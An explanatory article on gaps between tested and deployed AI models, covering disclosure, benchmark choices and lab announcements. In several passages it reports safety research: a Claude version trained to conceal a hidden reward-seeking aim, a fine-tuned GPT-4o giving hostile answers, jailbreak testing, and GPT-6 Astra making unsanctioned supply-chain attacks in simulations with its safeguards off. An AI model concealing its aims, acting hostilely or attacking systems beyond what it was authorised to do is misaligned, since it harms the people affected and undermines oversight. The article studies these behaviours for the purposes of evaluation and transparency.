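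The word "deliberately" is too strong, because OpenAI names each model and states which ones it mainly evaluated. But "GPT-5" refers to at least six models, and OpenAI has not published the size of any of them.

Other companies also disclose more about their open models than their closed ones. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of AI agents, includes a table of model sizes. It lists 2.8 billion active parameters for the open Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but no size for Moonshot's closed Kimi k1.5. It also lists no sizes for OpenAI's closed models from GPT-5.1 (November 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Google's technical report on Gemma 3, an open-weight family from March 2025, gives sizes of up to 27 billion parameters and training sets of up to 14 trillion tokens. Google launched Gemini 2.5 in the same month and earned none of the Transparency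 Index's four points for model information for it.

The survey's table lists GPT-5's size as "~300B" in the same column as sizes that developers published themselves. OpenAI has not disclosed this number, so it is presumably an outside estimate, which readers could easily mistake for an official figure.

### Models with public data and code

Researchers who download an open-weight model get its trained weights but not most of what went into training it. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released its first OLMo model in 2024, it published the training data, the training and evaluation code, and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. It took the same approach in November 2025 with Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

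The extra material lets researchers answer questions that they can't settle with gpt-oss. They can search the training data for benchmark questions to measure train-test overlap directly, which no company in the Transparency Index disclosed. They can compare checkpoints to find out when in training a model acquired an ability. If they have enough computing power, they can also change one part of the data, train again and compare the results.

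OLMo is a less reliable guide to the largest commercial models. If researchers find that a 32-billion-parameter model memorises text that appears many times in its training data, larger models probably do so too. But researchers can't use that finding to work out which texts OpenAI or Google used. Ai2 also has less to lose from openness than those companies, because it does not depend on selling access to its models.

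### Models altered for an experiment

Safety researchers sometimes need a model that misbehaves in a known way, so they make one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude to pursue the secret aim of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even when users would not want it. (A reward model is a program that grades answers during post-training.) The researchers trained this version of Claude on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and conceal its aim.

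Four teams that did not know the aim then tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages through an API, failed.

Marks and colleagues describe in detail how they gave the model its secret aim, but Claude's ordinary training remains largely undisclosed. Their experiment is not evidence that the commercial version of Claude has a hidden aim, because they planted this one. It is relevant to production models because most outside researchers who study a closed product have the same access as the fourth team. The comparison was small, with one model and four teams that differed in skill as well as access. An aim that arose by accident might also be easier or harder to find than a planted one.

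Researchers outside a company can also alter its product. OpenAI offers a service that lets customers train GPT-4o further. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used it to train the model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The altered model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Another version was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples explicitly asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That version did not give such answers.

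The researchers published their training examples, so others can repeat the experiment on any model they can train. They did not have GPT-4o's weights, so they could not publish them or look inside the model to find out what had changed. They therefore also ran the experiment on open-weight models. The effect was weaker but still appeared, so it is probably not peculiar to GPT-4o. The 20% figure applies only to one altered model and one set of questions. For customers who use GPT-4o unaltered, the relevant result is the one for the original model. A company that trains GPT-4o on its own data has reason to test it again afterwards.

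Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI gave versions of gpt-oss-120b further training in biological and chemical tasks and in hacking, to simulate what an attacker might do. Attackers can train away an open-weight model's tendency to refuse, and a company can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either area. OpenAI also found that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered version without such training.

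OpenAI did not release the altered versions. It did publish the results, and an appendix to the card lists recommendations from outside experts, including some that it did not adopt. Unlike the other two experiments, this one was meant to assess the released model directly, by estimating the worst that anyone could do with it. The estimate is too low if a stronger attack than OpenAI's is possible. The company argues that it had better training tools than most attackers would. That was probably true in 2025, but attackers can apply newer methods to the same weights as they are invented. Outsiders also have the weights, so they can at least try to beat OpenAI's result, which they could not do with GPT-5.

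### The mathematics release of October 2026

Outsiders know some of the most capable models only through results that the developer attributes to them. OpenAI's mathematical releases of 2026 are the best-documented example. During testing, an unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and OpenAI published the disproof in May. Around the start of August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model.

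The October results came from a newer model. OpenAI said in a September 21 statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that it had begun training this model on August 28. It said the model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. At that point OpenAI had told mathematicians that the results existed but had not shown them most of the proofs.

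On October 6, OpenAI published a collection of mathematics manuscripts with a short explanation, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computation involved. It did not publish the model, an account of its training or the full prompts.

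OpenAI identified two of the results as not following the standard procedure. One concerns where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and a person had edited its write-up for readability. The other proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems.

OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version might have problems and promised to correct them quickly. Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted whether the company had checked all the results properly. OpenAI plans to keep every earlier version of a paper public, so readers will be able to see its corrections.

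### What a checked proof settles

A proof in Lean is a file of definitions, statements and steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic, and the check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the file. Mathematicians can download the proof, run the check and get the same result even if OpenAI never releases the model.

People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't. A commenter on a blog post about Navier–Stokes worried that a million lines of Lean could contain a hidden assumption equivalent to the conclusion. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader needs to examine only that list, the final statement and the definitions in it, while the computer checks the rest. Some formal proofs also rely on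 accepted results that nobody has yet written in Lean, and these proofs are only as reliable as those results.

This kind of check doesn't show how the model found the proof. The theorem would still be true if a mathematician had supplied the main idea, or if the model had failed two hundred times first. Yet much of the interest in the October release came from claims about how easily the model had found its results. Outsiders can't confirm those claims without the prompts, the records of the attempts or the model itself.

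One claim developers make is that the model needed hardly any help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that "most results" came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, while Constantin's version is "nearly every paper". Even under the stronger wording, the prompt could contain only the problem, or it could include a page of advice on how to approach it. The count may also leave out earlier prompts that produced nothing.

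OpenAI reported that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription. OpenAI was using the product as a unit of measurement, and a subscriber could not have obtained the result in three hours because the model was not available in ChatGPT. The average also appears to exclude failed attempts. If each family of results counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems it received. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success required the equivalent of about 32 hours. Both assumptions are crude, since a family may cover several problems or only part of one, but counting the failed attempts makes a large difference to the estimate.

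That number improved on OpenAI's disclosure in August, when the company described its publication as "a selection of ten results". The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI's cost figure was also easy to misread. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost about $2,000 at the prices of Sol, a model it already sold. Willison took this as the cost of each problem, but the wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 each. Either way, the figure is based on Sol's prices, and Astra may have cost more to run.

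The physicist and blogger Peter Woit argued in September that companies should have to publish such details. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), he proposed that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science by requiring anyone who uses AI agents to find a proof to explain exactly how they did it. Other researchers could then learn the method, and mathematicians could treat a result from a one-line prompt differently from one that took human insight.

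Woit also thought it would help settle who deserves credit. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on Navier–Stokes with AI agents for about a year when OpenAI started on the problem. OpenAI says it began on September 1 after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge. A valid proof can't show whether the model's training data or prompts contained other people's unfinished work.

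Several commenters objected. One wrote that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Another noted that repeating the work would require the weights, and a third that few people could afford the computation. Woit cites an estimate of more than $10 million for the Navier–Stokes effort. These are good objections to requiring prompts and records before accepting a theorem, but much weaker reasons for a company to withhold them when it advertises what its model can do. Woit replied that the purpose was to help mathematicians understand the new tools, which does not require anyone to repeat the whole run.

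The commenter who raised the point about the weights also noted that OpenAI had given some details of the number of tokens and how its agents worked on Navier–Stokes, so the charge that the announcements came with "no information at all" about the method was too strong.

### The mathematicians' requests and OpenAI's answer

Similar complaints had appeared earlier. UC San Diego Today's *The Leiden Declaration provides a framework for human-centered math research*, an article about a statement that mathematicians issued in June 2026, notes that AI companies reveal little about how their models solve problems or what data they learned from. In September the mathematicians gained a more direct channel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had approached several of them about an external advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead.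 The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, all winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Some mathematicians suspected that AGMAI would serve OpenAI. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replied that its members were unpaid and, apart from confidentiality obligations, had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public. The group's first recommendations are better evidence of its independence than these assurances. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), published on September 29 after a survey that drew more than 600 replies, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

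The rest of the document is for companies that continue anyway. When a mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI wants the usual preprint, peer review and talks. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it made a longer list of requests, which OpenAI said it had drawn on for the October release.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that such testing should continue, and that it was working to release the model |
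| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Did not publish the full prompts |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Gave statistics on the number of problems attempted |
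| Put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Write the proofs in Lean or a similar language as far as possible | Did so for many, and promised more |
| Pay for work to understand the results, with independent non-profits deciding how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

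OpenAI did more to meet the requests that help mathematicians check and use the proofs than those that would help them judge the model. Its ten summaries cover fewer than 3% of the 372 families of results, and readers can't tell whether they are typical. The total it gave, about 4,000 problems, also falls short of what AGMAI wanted, because a total doesn't separate failures on minor puzzles from failures on famous conjectures, which mean very different things.

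The disagreement over testing is harder to resolve. AGMAI fears a two-tier system in which companies with private models get ahead of everyone else, and the Navier–Stokes episode shows why mathematicians worry. A research group can work on a problem for a year and then have to compete with a company that has a stronger model and millions of dollars for computing. OpenAI replied that it needs to test internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields. Open problems do make good tests, since no published answer can be in the training data. But this is a better reason for testing than for keeping the tests secret. OpenAI could keep using open problems and still give outside mathematicians early access or publish the prompts.

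Releasing the model would let mathematicians give it new problems and see how often a single prompt is enough. They would still need to know whether their checkpoint, tools and amount of test-time compute matched those used to produce the 722 papers.

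## How the model tested can differ from the model sold

Customers have much the same problem as those mathematicians, because the model tested for a published score can differ in five ways from the product sold under the same name.

| What can differ | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Which saved version the testers used, and whether customers get that version |
| Post-training | Whether the tested version and the product had the same post-training, and whether it included material from the benchmark |
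| Test-time compute | The reasoning setting and the number of attempts at each question, and whether customers can buy the same |
| Scaffold | The prompt, tools and procedure that the testers used, and whether customers have them |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on during the test, and which are on in the product |

In September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). This is plausible for two late checkpoints in similar scaffolds, but some differences are much larger. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Customers who pay for Astra don't necessarily get the scaffold that produced the higher score.

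The model tested can also use a different amount of test-time compute from the model sold. Forlini found that OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might change the score back, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol.

Two checkpoints can share a name and still get different results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

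That gap could be due to chance, since two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. Readers can't tell from the name "Claude Mythos Preview" which set of results applies. A developer may also update a product after the test, or publish scores for a version it doesn't sell, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4.

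Safeguards can change which model responds to a customer. On some sensitive topics, an older model responded in place of Fable 5, so testing Fable 5 alone on those topics would not have measured the responses customers received.

Differences in post-training are the hardest to notice from outside, because the developer can change the method without changing the name. This misled much of the research community in 2022.

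### text-davinci-002 and the InstructGPT paper

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a group of GPT-3 models with further training in following instructions. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company said that these models were now the default on its API. Ouyang et al., in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, described how OpenAI had trained them. The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which had three steps:

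1. People wrote good answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The model wrote new answers and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

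Many researchers used text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models on the API, and assumed that OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In October 2022 they learned from OpenAI's new model index for researchers that the company had trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, by a method it called FeedME. The next model, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF.

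FeedME is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. People wrote some of the examples, and the rest were answers by earlier models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7 for quality.

RLHF and FeedME both use human ratings to make good answers more likely, so a one-sentence summary of RLHF could be mistaken for a description of FeedME. But FeedME trains the model differently, by having it imitate only the answers that people have already chosen as good, so it never learns from bad ones.

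In RLHF, the model learns from its own new answers, including bad ones, and each adjustment changes what it writes next. The reward model also scores answers that no person has read. The model being trained can therefore drift towards answers that score well for reasons its trainers did not intend. This is less of a danger when a model copies examples that people have approved.

This difference mattered to researchers trying to explain the model's behaviour. One widely discussed analysis concerned "mode collapse", the tendency of text-davinci-002 to give nearly the same answer repeatedly where many answers would do. The analysis attributed this to RLHF, including in its title. Its author changed the title and added a correction after learning that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, which ruled out the explanation but left the observations intact.

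RLHF remained a possible cause of mode collapse, because models that had definitely been trained with it behaved similarly. The correction suggested that at least one other training method could also cause it, but this was uncertain. Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, said that the top-rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have acquired the behaviour from their answers. Outsiders could not check this because they did not know how OpenAI had trained those models.

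Researchers also had to reconsider comparisons between text-davinci-002 and the original GPT-3. The index showed that text-davinci-002 belonged to a newer series, GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI had not previously made public. Anyone who had compared the two models to measure the effect of instruction training had unknowingly compared two different base models as well.

OpenAI had published a warning in a footnote to the January announcement. It said that the InstructGPT models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", and promised to describe the method in a later publication. The footnote did not name the models it applied to or mention that the method involved no reinforcement learning.

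People later disagreed online about whether OpenAI had misled its readers. One critic accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months, and challenged others to name anyone who had understood the matter correctly before the index came out. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that, although some OpenAI researchers had corrected it, the company had done little to do so.

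The footnote told readers that the models on the API were not the ones in the paper, which is a good defence against the charge of lying, but it was a poor disclosure. It called the training method "slightly different", which understates the absence of reinforcement learning, the "RL" in RLHF. Readers of the announcement's main text would also naturally conclude that the API models were trained with RLHF, because it described RLHF, called the resulting models InstructGPT and then said that InstructGPT was the default on the API.

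The same ambiguity affects the scores in the announcement. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result was for the paper's models, though the models on the API were trained on the same feedback and probably had a similar advantage. A list of model names and their training methods would have prevented most of the confusion. The index eventually provided one, but OpenAI has since taken it down, and it survives only in a web archive.

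### o3-preview and the o3 that OpenAI released

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, four months before releasing it. It invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, to test it and present the results at the model's launch event. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. These tasks are easy for most people, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

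ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's scores on 100 non-public tasks at two levels of computation. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the second run used more computation only because it made more attempts. At the price later set for o3-pro, a related product, the 6-attempt run would have cost about $26 per task and the 1,024-attempt run $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

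OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the results and calls the earlier version o3-preview.

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (December 2024) | 6 attempts per task ("low compute") | 76% |
| o3-preview (December 2024) | 1,024 attempts per task ("high compute") | 88% |
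| o3 (April 2025) | Low reasoning | 41% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| o3 (April 2025) | High reasoning | No official score |

For o3-preview, "low" refers to the number of attempts, but for the released o3 it refers to how long the model reasons. The drop from 76% to 41% therefore does not measure how much ability the model lost between December and April.

ARC Prize gave no official score for high reasoning because the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, since tasks that took longer tended to go wrong. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30%. A developer who wanted a flattering number could have published the 82%, which was accurate for the tasks the model finished.

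OpenAI confirmed that the two versions were different, and ARC Prize listed five differences:

1. The released o3 is a different model from o3-preview.
2. The released o3 can process images, while o3-preview handled only text.
3. OpenAI does not offer o3-preview's level of test-time compute in the product.
4. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. It did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI data, though the model had probably seen some of it, since the tasks are public.
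5. OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and other product uses.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that, according to OpenAI, the released model is smaller than the tested one and has a different architecture. This is a rare disclosure about the size of a closed OpenAI model, although it doesn't include a number.

Training on the public set was legitimate, because those tasks are meant for training and the 100 scored tasks are separate. ARC Prize also disclosed the training in its December article. But training on similar puzzles can raise a score without making a model better at other kinds of reasoning, and ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without that training. The April results don't show how much the training helped, because the model's size, computation and tuning had also changed.

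The figures for the released model were the most relevant to customers. They were still good, and ARC Prize called o3 at medium reasoning the strongest publicly available model it had tested. But the title of ARC Prize's December article had called the tested model just "OpenAI o3", the name of the future product.

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in the December demonstration, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. It also noted that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI tested the released model in April, and it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

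Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more test-time compute. The two organisations also used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI).

The change in problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all the earlier problems, a model that solved the same 45 and no others would still have scored 15.5%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the scaffold, the amount of computation or the differences between the two versions of o3.

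Differences in computation may well explain the gap between the scores. When OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, presented the 25% score in December, he said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Business Ghana. OpenAI's published results that month also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so careful readers could have known that 25% was the upper end of a range. But they couldn't tell from "aggressive" how much computation the model used, or whether they would be able to buy it.

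Epoch AI is more specific about its own tests. It publishes its prompt, allows each model a million tokens per problem, and lets the model run Python code. It raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, so earlier scores may understate what a model could do with the current limit.

In June 2026 Epoch AI also released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. So neither of o3's scores is directly comparable with a score on the corrected version.

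OpenAI attributed the lower scores to making o3 a better product. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the released version was faster and better suited to real-world use than the one demonstrated in December. Candid.Technology quotes Zhou as saying OpenAI had made it "more cost efficient" and "more useful in general".

This is a reasonable product design, since few customers would pay $26, let alone $4,560, for an answer to a puzzle. It also explains why the released model might do worse on these two benchmarks and still be more useful to most people. But these reasons don't justify treating the December scores as o3's scores after April. OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by giving the preview its own name from the start and publishing new scores for the released model next to the old ones.

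### A hacking test with the safeguards off

Safety testers sometimes deliberately test a model without the safeguards it is sold with. On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. The summary of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", as they are in public use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a blog post for a wider audience, gives the same warning in its second paragraph.

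*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. AISI disclosed that it built the test range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. AISI also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start, and that nobody was defending the network.

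| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the title of Constantin's article refer to one run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Still, the model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that this model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would have been less than 5%.

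Anyone who wanted to use the product for such an attack would first have to get past its safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests for prohibited help with hacking. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky and monitors users it considers high-risk more closely.

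For an attack through the product to work, therefore, the attacker has to get the model's help and the model then has to succeed. AISI measured the second step. Its results can't be combined with OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate to estimate how often a real attack would work. An attacker can try many jailbreaks and needs only one to work, which makes the safeguards weaker than that rate suggests. But an attack that takes 15 hours gives classifiers and human reviewers many chances to notice it, which the refusal rate doesn't count.

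AISI had run this kind of test in September to see whether GPT-6 Astra would make unauthorised attacks during simulated hacking exercises. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off the classifiers to measure "what the model attempts with no interventions". If the classifiers had been on and no attack had gone through, the testers could not have told whether the model had behaved well or a classifier had stopped it.

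The same reasoning applies to Zero Energy. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed with its safeguards on, AISI would not have known whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards had blocked it. Safeguards can also fail. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without OpenAI's classifiers, and a developer's own staff may use versions with fewer restrictions. Governments and companies preparing for those cases need to know what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, and AISI said its results supported this rating. The rating concerns ability, so a test without safeguards was the right kind of evidence for it.

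Readers can infer more about the product from a model's failure in such a test than from its success. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy with its safeguards off, so a customer with the same tools and amount of computation probably could not do so with them on. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, but that does not mean that any subscriber can break into a well-defended company for $168. To find out what a subscriber could do, testers would have to use the version on sale, leave its safeguards on and try to get past them.

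## How benchmark scores are chosen for a launch announcement

Even if the tested model is the one on sale, its developer decides which results to announce. A launch chart compares the new model with a few others on a few benchmarks. The developer chooses the benchmarks, the rival models, the number of attempts at each question, the scaffold and sometimes the variant of the model. Each choice may be reasonable, but it can also raise the score without changing what customers get.

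### Benchmarks and rivals

OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. The tables further down include less flattering results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. OpenAI published all these numbers, but the opening doesn't mention that Astra scored below Fable 5.1 on both tests or that it beat its predecessor by only 0.3 points on the index.

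Eight rows of the tables are labeled "internal", meaning that outsiders can't run the test. Campsie and colleagues point out that a company's own test isn't necessarily bad, since companies often write new tests because the old ones no longer measure what they care about. But the rivals' cells in these eight rows are mostly empty, so the rows are better evidence of progress over OpenAI's earlier model than of a lead over anyone else.

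OpenAI compared Astra with three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but left out Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released the same week. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the scores the companies announced on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where Muse Spark scored 75.4% and Astra 74.1%. The gap is too small to settle which model is better, and OpenAI may not have had time to add a column. Still, the omission helped OpenAI's claim on the same page that Astra was "the best model for software engineering to date".

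Some developers compare a new model mainly with their own previous one, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, objects that nobody outside the company can check such a comparison. This objection is fair for results that depend on settings only the seller can see, but too strong for public benchmarks, which anyone can run on both models while both remain on sale.

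A launch table can also show competitors ahead of the new model. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest*, competitors had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks in the table xAI published for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. xAI said it had used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each competitor.

Developers often borrow rivals' scores in this way instead of running the tests themselves. Marie doesn't object to borrowing as such, provided that the developer names the source and the test conditions match. The trouble is that the new model may get a fresh test with the newest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, while its rivals get older scores from weaker settings. Conditions vary so much that the same model can have quite different scores in different companies' tables:

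| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |

Meta reported far higher AutomationBench scores for both of its rivals than they reported for themselves, so it was not simply trying to make them look worse. Marie suspects the discrepancies come from differences in the benchmark's version, the scaffold, the tools, the budget or the scoring. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, the discrepancy is partly explained by the setup. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that works without internet access and kept the official settings, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading.

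### One answer or sixty-four

In February 2025 xAI announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attributes the score to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". In cons@64, short for "consensus at 64", the model answers each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counts as final.

xAI also published scores for a single answer. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives both, along with the score of OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning, to which an OpenAI employee had drawn attention.

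| Model | One answer per question | Majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

With one answer each, o3-mini beats both Grok models. Both Grok models come out ahead only if their 64 answers count against o3-mini's one.

Majority voting helps because a model's correct answers agree with each other, while its mistakes often don't. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and gives any particular wrong number in at most 10%. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 64 attempts the right number appears about 26 times and the most common wrong one about six times, so the vote is almost always correct. If the model instead made the same mistake in 60% of its attempts, the vote would almost always be wrong. Voting therefore helps on problems where the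 model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and 64 attempts take about 64 times as much computation as one.

Babushkin, an xAI employee, replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts. Tech Edition (2025) notes that those charts mainly compared OpenAI's models with one another. The reply would be a weak defence in any case, because a rival's bad chart doesn't make xAI's sound. xAI's better defence is that it named the method and published both sets of scores. It also had fairer evidence for its smaller model. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini at high effort on three other benchmarks. An outside researcher later compiled a chart of nearly every model's majority-of-64 score, which gave readers the comparison they needed to judge xAI's headline number.

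Another method, called pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI reported both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

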